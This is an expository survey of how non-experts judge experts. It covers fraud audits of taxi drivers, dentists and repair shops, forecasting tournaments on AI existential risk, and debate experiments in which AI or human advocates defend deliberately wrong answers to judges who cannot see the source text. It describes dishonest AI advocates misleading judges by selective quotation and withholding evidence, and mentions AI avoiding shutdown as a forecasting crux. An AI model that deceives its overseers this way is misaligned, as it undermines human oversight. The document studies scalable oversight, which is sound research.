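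A dishonest mechanic can exploit this by replacing a whole radiator when a new gasket would have stopped the leak (*overtreatment*), fitting only the gasket when the radiator is beyond repair (*undertreatment*), or fitting the gasket and charging for a radiator (*overcharging*).

Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013), in *What Drives Taxi Drivers*, studied this kind of fraud in Athens. Undercover passengers took 348 rides on 16 routes, travelling in groups of three who left the same place for the same destination a minute or two apart. One passenger named the destination in Greek. Another also said, in Greek, that they didn't know the city, and the third said the same in English. Fares follow the same rules throughout Greece, so a Greek visitor would probably know them, while a foreigner might know neither the fares nor the streets. Hidden satellite loggers recorded each route so the researchers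 could calculate the correct fare.

*Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) reports that drivers hardly ever took the apparent locals on detours, and that the detours for both kinds of stranger were about twice as long on average. Drivers overcharged about 20% of the apparent foreigners, compared with about 5% of the other passengers. They seem to have cheated passengers on whatever those passengers appeared not to understand. Most drivers were honest, though. Incompetence is unlikely to explain what the rest did, since it would not depend on what the passenger said.

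Incompetence is harder to rule out in dentistry. In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) sent one patient to 180 Swiss dentists with the same X-ray. The patient had slight decay in the enamel of a tooth, which did not need a filling according to Swiss guidelines and four reference dentists. Fifty of the dentists (28%) recommended fillings. Each proposed between one and six, and together they proposed filling at least 13 different teeth.

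Some of these dentists may have sincerely misread the X-ray. But dentists with more free time were more likely to recommend unnecessary work. The probability of such a recommendation fell by more than one percentage point for each extra day a patient would have to wait for an appointment. This suggests that at least some of the advice depended on the dentist's need for business.

In other markets, experts were less honest when the client had less reason to check the bill. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes an experiment in which undercover customers took computers to Austrian repair shops. The average bill was about €70, but it was more than 80% higher when the customer said an insurer would pay. The shops replaced parts unnecessarily and charged for more hours than they had worked.

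These audits measure how often experts mislead people but not how often people notice, because the passengers in Athens were working for the researchers and the dental patient knew beforehand that no filling was needed. The drivers' behaviour suggests that they expected real newcomers to the city not to notice a detour, but the experiment did not test this.

### Liability, proof and competition

Dulleck and colleagues tested possible remedies in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Each seller set prices for a cheap treatment and an expensive one. The buyer then decided whether to trade, without knowing which treatment they needed. If the buyer agreed, the seller learned what the buyer needed, chose a treatment and sent a bill. The expensive treatment always solved the problem, but the cheap one was worthless to a buyer who needed the expensive one.

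In some versions, a *liability* rule required sellers to provide a treatment that worked. In others, a *verifiability* rule let them charge only for the treatment they had provided. The table gives the results for buyers and sellers who were paired at random and could not recognise each other later. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the participants achieved.

| | Neither rule | Verifiability only | Liability only | Both rules |
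|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Efficiency | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Undertreatment | 53% | 60% | impossible | impossible |
| Overcharging | 88% | impossible | 75% | impossible |

Liability made a large difference and verifiability made almost none, although in theory either should have been enough. Verifiability is supposed to work through prices. Suppose a small repair costs a mechanic €20 and a large one €60. A mechanic who charges €60 and €100 earns €40 either way, and so has no reason to recommend the wrong repair. But when only verifiability applied, sellers chose prices like these about 4% of the time. They nearly always set prices that made the cheap treatment more profitable, and then often provided it to people who needed the expensive one.

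Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but it did not make the market more efficient when neither rule applied. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before also had little effect on efficiency. Even with neither rule in force, 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

### Honest advice without detection

Of the 180 dentists, 130 correctly recommended no filling. A patient who believed whatever the dentist said would have received good advice 72% of the time, even with no ability to detect bad advice. If clients in some market are usually well served, it may be because the experts are honest or have something to lose by cheating.

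Under liability, for example, a mechanic must redo a failed repair for free, so the customer only has to notice that the car still doesn't work. The customer doesn't need to understand the original diagnosis or know whether the mechanic lied. However, liability doesn't prevent unnecessary repairs, because the car will run well afterwards. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), which tests AI models as the experts in this kind of market, notes that liability is imperfectly enforced.

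Second opinions can work similarly. Suppose that a dentist earns €40 from a patient who needs only a check-up, and €100 by persuading the patient to have a needless filling. If 70% of patients who are told they need a filling go elsewhere and don't come back, lying earns the dentist only €30 on average. Patients don't have to know who is lying. They may leave because fillings are expensive, even if they need one. But in one possible outcome of a model that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, every expert lies and no client seeks a second opinion, because clients expect the next expert to lie too.

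A few knowledgeable clients can also protect the rest, because they can damage a dishonest expert's reputation. Suppose a mechanic would gain €60 from an unnecessary repair, but one customer in ten would find out and cost the mechanic €1,000 in future business. The expected loss per repair is €100, which exceeds the gain, so a mechanic who can't tell which customers would find out does better to treat them all honestly. The taxi drivers in Athens could tell which passengers were unlikely to catch them, because passengers who were strangers to the city said so.

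So far, field experiments have not found that mentioning a second opinion helps. In some of the dental visits, the patient said they had also sent the X-ray to an online service and were waiting for its diagnosis. Gottschalk and colleagues found no significant change in the dentists' recommendations.

Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021), in *On the value of second opinions*, took computers with damaged memory to 103 German repair shops. When the customer mentioned another shop's diagnosis, 74% of shops fixed the computer, and 76% did when the customer didn't. The average price of a successful repair rose from €189 to €228 when the customer mentioned a diagnosis. It was highest, at €242, when the customer repeated a false diagnosis that the fault was irreparable.

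These results conflict with an earlier laboratory experiment in which second opinions made a market more efficient. Bindra and colleagues suggest that repairers may already assume that any customer might go elsewhere. A customer who has already been to another shop might then seem likely to accept the next offer, and one who repeats a false diagnosis shows how little they know about computers.

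## Forecasting tournaments in which experts argue with generalists

Goldman thought an expert's track record might be a novice's best evidence about that expert. Few mechanics could tell a customer how often their diagnoses have been right, but many forecasters can say how accurate they have been. In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for future events, such as wars or election results, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are clear. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, sponsored a large tournament from 2011 to 2015. The winning team used the scores to identify *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate records, mostly on geopolitical questions less than two years ahead.

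The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while answering 50% every time scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that superforecasters scored 0.096 on one set of questions and the general public about 0.121. Being off by 31 percentage points on every question would produce the first score, and being off by 35 would produce the second. *ForecastBench* (2024) collected the forecasts and scored each group's median, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast.

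Superforecasters are far better than most jurors at weighing evidence, but like jurors, they usually know less about a technical subject than the specialists who try to persuade them. When superforecasters and specialists argue, researchers can see whether better-informed people can persuade sceptical generalists and, if the answer later becomes known, whether the generalists should have been persuaded. Nobody in the tournaments described here had to defend a false answer, so these tournaments don't show whether superforecasters would notice a deception.

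### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that there were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But she also reports in the same article that 88 superforecasters answered a single question, so the two totals are probably swapped.

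Over four stages, participants refined their forecasts and written reasons in discussion with a team. The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. These rules were meant to keep participants from profiting by persuading others of something false, as a lawyer can with a jury.

The groups still disagreed at the end. These are their median estimates for 2100. The expert estimates in the AI rows come from AI specialists, while those in the other rows come from experts on every topic.

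| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction, from any cause | 1% | 6% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them soon. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future.

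The discussion may also have been poor. In comments on the institute's announcement, participants described hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for a reply. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) quotes a participant who had forgotten that some smart people considered recent AI progress mostly hype, and was unprepared to argue against them.

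Since nobody could check forecasts for 2100, the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the other superforecasters and experts would say, a method it calls *reciprocal scoring*. People who did well at it tended to give lower estimates of risk. The five AI experts with the best scores put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. High scores could be a sign of better judgment, but Hadshar notes that superforecasters beat experts only at predicting other superforecasters, whom they may have known better.

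### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Rosenberg and colleagues designed a follow-up in which participants engaged with each other much more closely. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, had recommended many of them.

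1. Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.
2. The participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views.
3. Each pair looked for *cruxes*, which are questions, usually with an answer by 2030, that would change their minds about the risk. The participants and researchers came up with about 250.
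4. The researchers turned the most promising ideas into 33 short forecasting questions and a few longer ones. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what they would think about the risk if it happened.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

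Argument explained little of even this small change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited how governments and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4's release. Five sceptics raised their estimates because they had changed their minds, four lowered theirs, and the sceptics' mean fell slightly, from 0.54% to 0.46%. The better-informed side therefore did not move the generalists in any consistent direction.

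Adversarial collaborations sometimes change minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. But many of those collaborations produced new studies, whereas the participants in the AI project mostly had to argue about events that had not happened.

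### What the two groups disagreed about

Simple misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a survey after the project, each group listed the other's best arguments much as the other group would have. But some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument without understanding it well.

Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of the disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

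Part of the reason is mathematical. A consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. A confident sceptic therefore can't expect any single piece of evidence to change their estimate much, even if a surprising result would change their mind.

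The groups disagreed more about timing. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. They also disagreed about how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond to the danger.

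Some differences went beyond AI. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began with the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

The obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described give a judge good reason to be wary of long chains of reasoning. But the same caution would lead a judge to reject a true conclusion that could be supported only by a long argument. The collaboration cannot show whether the sceptics made that mistake, because nobody yet knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

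### Who was right about the near term

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions do have answers. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the institute scored them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that came about:

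| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Results on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Results on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The superforecasters would have done better on all four questions if they had moved towards the experts' forecasts, although most of these results surprised the experts too. In 2022, the superforecasters' median date for the olympiad gold was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. Anyone who underestimates AI progress in general will probably get all four questions wrong, so these mistakes are not independent.

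On climate technology, deferring to the experts would have made the superforecasters less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

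Across all 38 questions, neither group was more accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) also compared participants with educated members of the public, whose average score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, or at about the 3rd percentile. Ordinary people might therefore have gained a lot by listening to either group, even though the two groups had little to gain from each other on average.

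Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as individual superforecasters and experts. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The superforecasters' general assumption that the world changes slowly was therefore reasonable for many questions, but it failed badly for AI.

### How far a track record can be trusted

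The superforecasters' records on geopolitics were little help in predicting their errors about AI. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that skill at forecasting in one field doesn't necessarily carry over to another, and that experts are often poor forecasters even in their own field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test results from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated it.

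Even a track record in the right field may not settle a question about the distant future. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. An outsider therefore could not use the participants' accuracy so far to decide whether to believe 0.38% or 3%.

### What written reasons reveal

When a forecaster has no track record, a judge may have only the forecaster's explanation. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) showed that the language of explanations can help identify skilled forecasters. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, tested this on 55,463 forecasts from the IARPA tournament, each with written reasons. They used the AI model GPT-4o to check every explanation for 60 features, such as the use of past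 frequencies or signs of extreme confidence, and combined the results into one score. They also compared these scores with ratings people had given some of the explanations during the tournament.

For each reported correlation *r*, the table gives the chance that a judge would pick the more accurate of two options by always choosing the higher-rated one. This chance is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π if ratings and accuracy are jointly normal.

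| What the judge compares | Correlation with accuracy | Chance of choosing the more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Two forecasts, using people's ratings | 0.07 | 52% |
| Two forecasts, using the AI scores | 0.23 | 57% |
| Two forecasters, using people's ratings | 0.40 | 63% |
| Two forecasters, using the AI scores | 0.50 | 67% |

Luck lowers the figures for single forecasts, since an event correctly given a 10% chance still happens one time in ten. The figures for forecasters are higher because each is based on an average over at least ten of a person's explanations. A juror who hears an expert explain one conclusion is in a position more like that of someone comparing single forecasts.

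People tended to rate longer explanations higher (the correlation between the ratings and a measure of length was 0.62), although forecasts with longer explanations were no more accurate. People did better in a separate, more recent set of forecasts, where their ratings of helpfulness were about as informative as the AI scores for single forecasts.

Explanations were more useful for spotting weak forecasters than for choosing among good ones. Accuracy rose steeply with the score among forecasters in the bottom third and much more gradually in the top third. Poor explanations tended to oversimplify the question or focus on the particular case without mentioning how often similar things had happened. Accuracy in the previous year was a better guide than explanations for comparing forecasters, but explanations were better for judging a single forecast.

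These forecasters had little incentive to disguise poor reasoning. An advocate who wanted to mislead a judge could mention past frequencies, avoid sounding too certain and write at length while arguing for a false conclusion. The correlations would probably be weaker if forecasters knew readers used these features to decide whom to trust.

### Whether team discussion helps

Discussion may still be useful for forecasting, even though it didn't produce agreement about AI risk. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that people working in teams in the IARPA tournament forecast more accurately than people working alone. Teammates can share news and correct one another's mistakes, and on short-range geopolitical questions they soon find out who was right.

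Karvetski and colleagues found that forecasters whose explanations agreed with a teammate tended to be more accurate, but this may be because they had better teammates. Explicit disagreement appeared in fewer than 1% of explanations, so the researchers left it out of the analysis. These teams may therefore have benefited more from sharing information than from the kind of confrontation seen in a courtroom or a debate.

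Combining forecasts can also help even when participants don't persuade each other. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. But the median, like a majority vote, cannot correct a mistake that most of the group shares, such as underestimating how fast AI would progress.

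## Debate experiments in which the judge cannot see the source text

Between 2022 and 2024, several experiments tested whether debate helps people find the true answers to questions about a short story when the advocates have read it and the judge has not. They used stories because anyone who reads one can check a claim about its plot, which nobody can yet do for a forecast about AI in 2100.

The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Most of the passages were little-known science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words from the mid-20th century. One advocate defended the right answer and another defended a tempting wrong one. General knowledge helped the judge little because the stories' events were invented.

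The judge's only hard evidence is *verified quotations*, which software has confirmed appear in the story. They serve the same purpose as the certificates in the disclosure models.

These are the founding results on debate with realistic questions. The advocates were people or AI models from 2023. Today's models are far more capable, so the results may understate how well they can argue for either side.

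### Written arguments that did not help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument was at most 500 characters and came with one to three short extracts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and it was five times as large for a wrong answer, which is harder to defend.

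The 194 judges could look at the whole story, but 90 seconds per question was too little time to read its 5,000 words. They saw the story alone in some rounds, with the extracts in others, and with both the extracts and the arguments in the rest.

The extracts helped, but the arguments added nothing. In about half of the questions, the wrong answers had fooled hurried readers and had also seemed the most plausible alternative to careful ones. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with extracts, and 71.7% with extracts and arguments. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding them too misleading. Judges were also slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, although the arguments for right answers were not longer than those for wrong ones.

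The writers had worked independently, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the opposing case. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a rebuttal to each argument. They allowed five minutes per judgment and kept only the better half of 32 candidate judges. These judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and extracts, 72.8% with the arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. None of these differences was statistically significant. Judges could also abstain, and did so on about 7% of questions.

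Poor writing probably doesn't explain this. The researchers graded a sample of the arguments and rebuttals, and the average scores were all above 7 out of 10. Most of the rebuttals addressed the opposing argument. Some questions, such as those about a story's mood, may have had two defensible answers.

However, the arguments in both experiments could add less than they would have for a judge who had seen nothing. Even without them, the judges could search the story and had extracts that advocates for both answers had picked out.

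### Debates between people

Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from the judge and let the judge question the advocates. Their 19 participants served as both advocates and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years.

1. The judge reads the question and the two answers, and gives a probability for each.
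2. Both advocates write opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge comments, asks questions and updates the probabilities, which the advocates can see. The judge then either stops or accepts a small penalty to continue.
4. If the judge continues, each advocate replies in turn, and the judge decides again whether to stop.

Each statement could contain up to 750 characters, including 250 of quotation, so one round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. The judges' scoring rule deducted 0.05 points for each extra round. Without some limit, the advocates could eventually quote the whole story and remove the knowledge gap. The deduction was small enough that a judge who was 90% sure would gain by continuing if another round was likely to raise that to 92%.

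In the consultancies, a single advocate had twice as much space per turn. The researchers also ran both formats with the AI model GPT-4 as the advocate, again with human judges.

| Advocates | Format | Sessions | Average rounds | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 2.7 | 84% |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 4.0 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 3.8 | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 4.2 | 80% |

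With human advocates, debate brought judges fairly close to the estimated accuracy ceiling of 92.5%. If judges would otherwise have scored 50% by guessing, debate closed 80% of the distance to the ceiling and consultancy closed 56%. These shares may be too high, because people in Khan and colleagues' experiment answered 60% of similar questions correctly without help. With a baseline of 60%, the shares would be 74% and 43%.

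Judges saw more evidence in consultancies than in debates but did worse. Human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% for the two debaters combined. When the consultant was dishonest, the judge chose the wrong answer 40% of the time.

Michael and colleagues found no detectable difference in judges' accuracy between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 was the advocate. GPT-4 was a weak debater. It quoted much less than the human advocates did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition, compared with 3% for people. It was also a poor liar. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. The researchers suggest that judges can infer the right answer from a clumsy lie but may never get such a clear signal from an honest consultant.

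### How a quotation decided one case

The researchers published several transcripts, including a debate and a consultancy on the same question about a spy story called *The Cool War*. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian agent, sold small arms to some Cubans. The right answer was that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

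The dishonest advocate had a good quotation, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans during the sale, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The honest advocate quoted a later passage in which two Cuban agents, arrested after a cache of arms was found, claim that a fat little Russian framed them. The judge overlooked the reference to arms and assigned a 70% probability to the wrong answer.

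The honest advocate protested and quoted a line in which Pashkov calls himself short and fat. The judge admitted the oversight and moved to 60% confidence in the right answer, but still didn't understand how selling arms to the Cubans could have framed them.

In reply, the honest advocate quoted the moment when Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice on the front seat of a stolen car, and a later passage in which the authorities find the car with an invoice for six cases of ammunition inside. The judge had asked the dishonest advocate for more of the sale scene, and that advocate quoted lines in which Pashkov slips an invoice into his pocket. The judge gave the right answer a 99% probability and ended the debate.

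Pashkov's remark about a disturbance was a genuine quotation throughout. It was misleading only until the judge learned about the invoice.

In the consultancy, a consultant defending the wrong answer relied on the same remark over eleven turns. When the judge asked what an opponent would cite, the consultant mentioned the arrests and said an opponent would have to "spin" them, but never quoted the Cubans' complaint or the line about the invoice in the car. The judge also asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, which did not help. The judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, while suspecting the consultant was hiding something.

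Two copies of GPT-4 also debated this question. They kept returning to the remark about a disturbance. The judge called the debate circular and ended it with 65% confidence in the right answer.

Another transcript shows that a determined judge can sometimes find the right answer without an opposing debater. The question was about the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person with a surgically adapted body, and the consultant claimed that it was superhuman powers. The judge kept asking for the text around lines the consultant had already quoted. Eventually the consultant had to reveal a law that let convicts shorten their sentences by working as changelings, and the judge got the answer right. Michael and colleagues say this outcome was not typical, and they picked all of these transcripts because they were interesting, not because they were representative.

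### Why judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues read every human debate and consultancy in which the judge chose the wrong answer, and labelled each mistake with one or more causes.

| Cause of the mistake | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest advocate failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest advocate | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest advocate exploited the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
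| Judge stopped after a single round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | does not apply | 52% |

Some of these mistakes look easy to prevent. A judge who stops after the opening statements has given neither advocate a chance to answer the other, so a rule requiring a second round would help. The researchers also suggest requiring another round whenever the judge switches sides, because some judges stopped immediately after changing their minds.

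The table also suggests that with stronger advocates, debates should improve and consultancies should get worse. A more skilled honest debater would miss less evidence, and a more skilled dishonest consultant would hide more of it.

This inference is weaker than it looks because the percentages come from only about 25 wrong verdicts in each format. The researchers also examined only cases that the honest side lost, so they naturally found mistakes by honest advocates. Dishonest advocates may have missed just as many opportunities in the debates they lost. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say such missed opportunities are hard to identify, because someone would have to invent a better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it.

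The debates about short stories showed little sign of the obfuscated arguments that had troubled Barnes and Christiano. But a dispute about a short story usually comes down to a few passages, whereas Barnes and Christiano's physics debates involved long chains of reasoning in which an error could be hard to find.

### What happened as advocates became more persuasive

Khan and colleagues used only AI advocates, which let them vary the advocates' skill and measure the effect. Their debates and consultancies lasted three rounds and had the same total word limit. In the main test with people, 21 judges made 953 judgments about 47 questions. The researchers also tested AI judges, as does later work such as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

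| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points for both human and AI judges. Consultancy raised it by 18 points for human judges but only 6 for AI judges. An AI judge with access to the story was 92.5% accurate.

The human judges were also somewhat underconfident in debates. They gave about two-thirds of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. An overseer could accept those verdicts and send the other questions for further checking.

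To make an advocate more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had it write up to 32 versions of each argument. A second AI model, which had access to neither the story nor the correct answer, chose among them based only on how likely each was to persuade a judge.

The researchers then held a tournament among 20 advocates, built from four AI models with different amounts of selection and revision. Each advocate argued for both right and wrong answers. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict how often one player will beat another. For example, GPT-4-Turbo with 16 versions to choose from was rated 141 points above Claude 2.1 with one version, a gap that implies it would win about 69% of their debates.

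Advocates did better when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive advocates. When two copies of the same model debated each other, judges were therefore more accurate if the model was more persuasive. In consultancy, however, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

Some arithmetic helps to explain the difference. Let *h* be the share of honest consultants whom the judge believes, and *d* the share of dishonest ones. If half of the consultants are dishonest, then:

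accuracy = ½ + ½(*h* − *d*)

If *h* is 80% and *d* is 50%, the judge is right 65% of the time. If the consultants then become more persuasive, raising *h* to 85% and *d* to 65%, accuracy falls to 60% because *d* rises more than *h*. If consultants became so persuasive that the judge always believed them, accuracy would be 50%.

A debate judge can side with only one advocate, so the judge's accuracy depends on the honest side's advantage, and an improvement that helps both sides equally doesn't change it. If an advocate is rated 100 points higher when defending the truth than when defending a falsehood, the judge of a debate between two copies of that advocate should be right about 64% of the time. An advantage of 200 points raises this to 76%.

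Persuasion probably favoured the truth in this experiment because the stories contained better evidence for the right answers, and skilled advocates were better at finding it. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters used more verified quotations and fewer invented ones, so their persuasiveness was partly skill with evidence. An advocate who became more persuasive through flattery or emotional appeals might not make judges more accurate.

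For consultancy, the researchers suggest that earlier training had already made the AI models good at defending true answers, so selecting the most persuasive versions would mostly have improved their defence of false ones.

The evidence for these trends comes mainly from AI judges. Khan and colleagues also tested two weaker advocates with human judges, who were less accurate on these advocates' debates than on GPT-4-Turbo's. However, the two produced similar results despite a 139-point gap in their ratings, and the questions differed from those in the main test. The results from Michael and colleagues fit the same pattern. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people as advocates raised accuracy from 78% to 84% in debate and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancy, but neither change was statistically significant.

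### Quotations, arguments and questions

Parrish and colleagues found that extracts helped judges but arguments didn't. Khan and colleagues saw something similar when they varied what advocates could show an AI judge. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to quotations apparently gave the dishonest side a chance to explain away awkward evidence. Accuracy fell further without quotations because advocates could then more easily make things up.

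Of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations to decide. AI judges needed explicit instructions to do this. With an early version of the instructions, they believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones.

Arguments can still help the judge. In the debate about *The Cool War*, the judge had evidence of a frame-up but did not yet understand how it worked, and asked the honest advocate to explain. Opposing advocates also choose which quotations the judge sees, so the contest between them helps even a judge who ignores their arguments.

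Michael and colleagues offer three reasons why debate helped in the later experiments when it hadn't helped Parrish's judges. Their own debates had no fixed length, so advocates always had to expect another reply. Their judges could ask questions. They also could not skim the story, which made them more dependent on the advocates.

The results from Khan and colleagues make the third reason the most convincing. Their debates had a fixed length, and people who could only read a finished transcript were as accurate as those who could question the debaters. Extra rounds didn't improve the accuracy of AI judges either. As in the debates of Michael and colleagues, the judges could not see the story. Parrish's judges, by contrast, already had most of the benefit of quotations, so debate could add little.

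### Whether the results would hold elsewhere

The judges had practice and feedback that jurors and other typical members of the public don't get. Khan and colleagues began with 30 people and gave them a week of practice on easier questions, showing them the right answers afterwards. They then removed nine who disagreed unusually often with the others or gave poor explanations. The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment learned the right answer after every debate, met to discuss their mistakes, and had practised misleading others as advocates. The best two were right in all 36 of the debates they judged.

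Khan and colleagues can reply that they selected judges without using the correct answers to the hard questions, so someone overseeing an AI system could do the same. Parrish and colleagues also selected their judges but found no benefit from arguments, so selection alone doesn't guarantee success.

Debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy in the 2023 experiment was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). By the same test, one more wrong verdict in a debate would have raised *p* to about 0.06. The data are compatible with a true advantage between roughly zero and 21 points. The researchers began the consultancies months after the debates, with a somewhat different mix of participants. When they adjusted for differences between judges, the result remained barely significant (*p* = 0.0487).

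Khan and colleagues provide better evidence that the advantage is real. They too found a gap of about ten points, which was clearly significant when judges only read the transcripts (*p* = 0.001) and barely significant when judges could ask questions (*p* = 0.048). Debate also beat consultancy in each of their smaller preliminary experiments that compared the two.

Consultancy is a harsh baseline for comparison with debate because the adviser defends the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues chose it to represent a worst case of training an AI system on human ratings, in which the system learns to defend whatever answer it has given. The even split between right and wrong answers also gives judges the same starting odds as in a debate.

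Another problem is that a judge in a consultancy hears only one side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a fairer comparison called *double consultancy*, in which an AI judge reads a separate case for each answer but neither consultant responds to the other.

| Format | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
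| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

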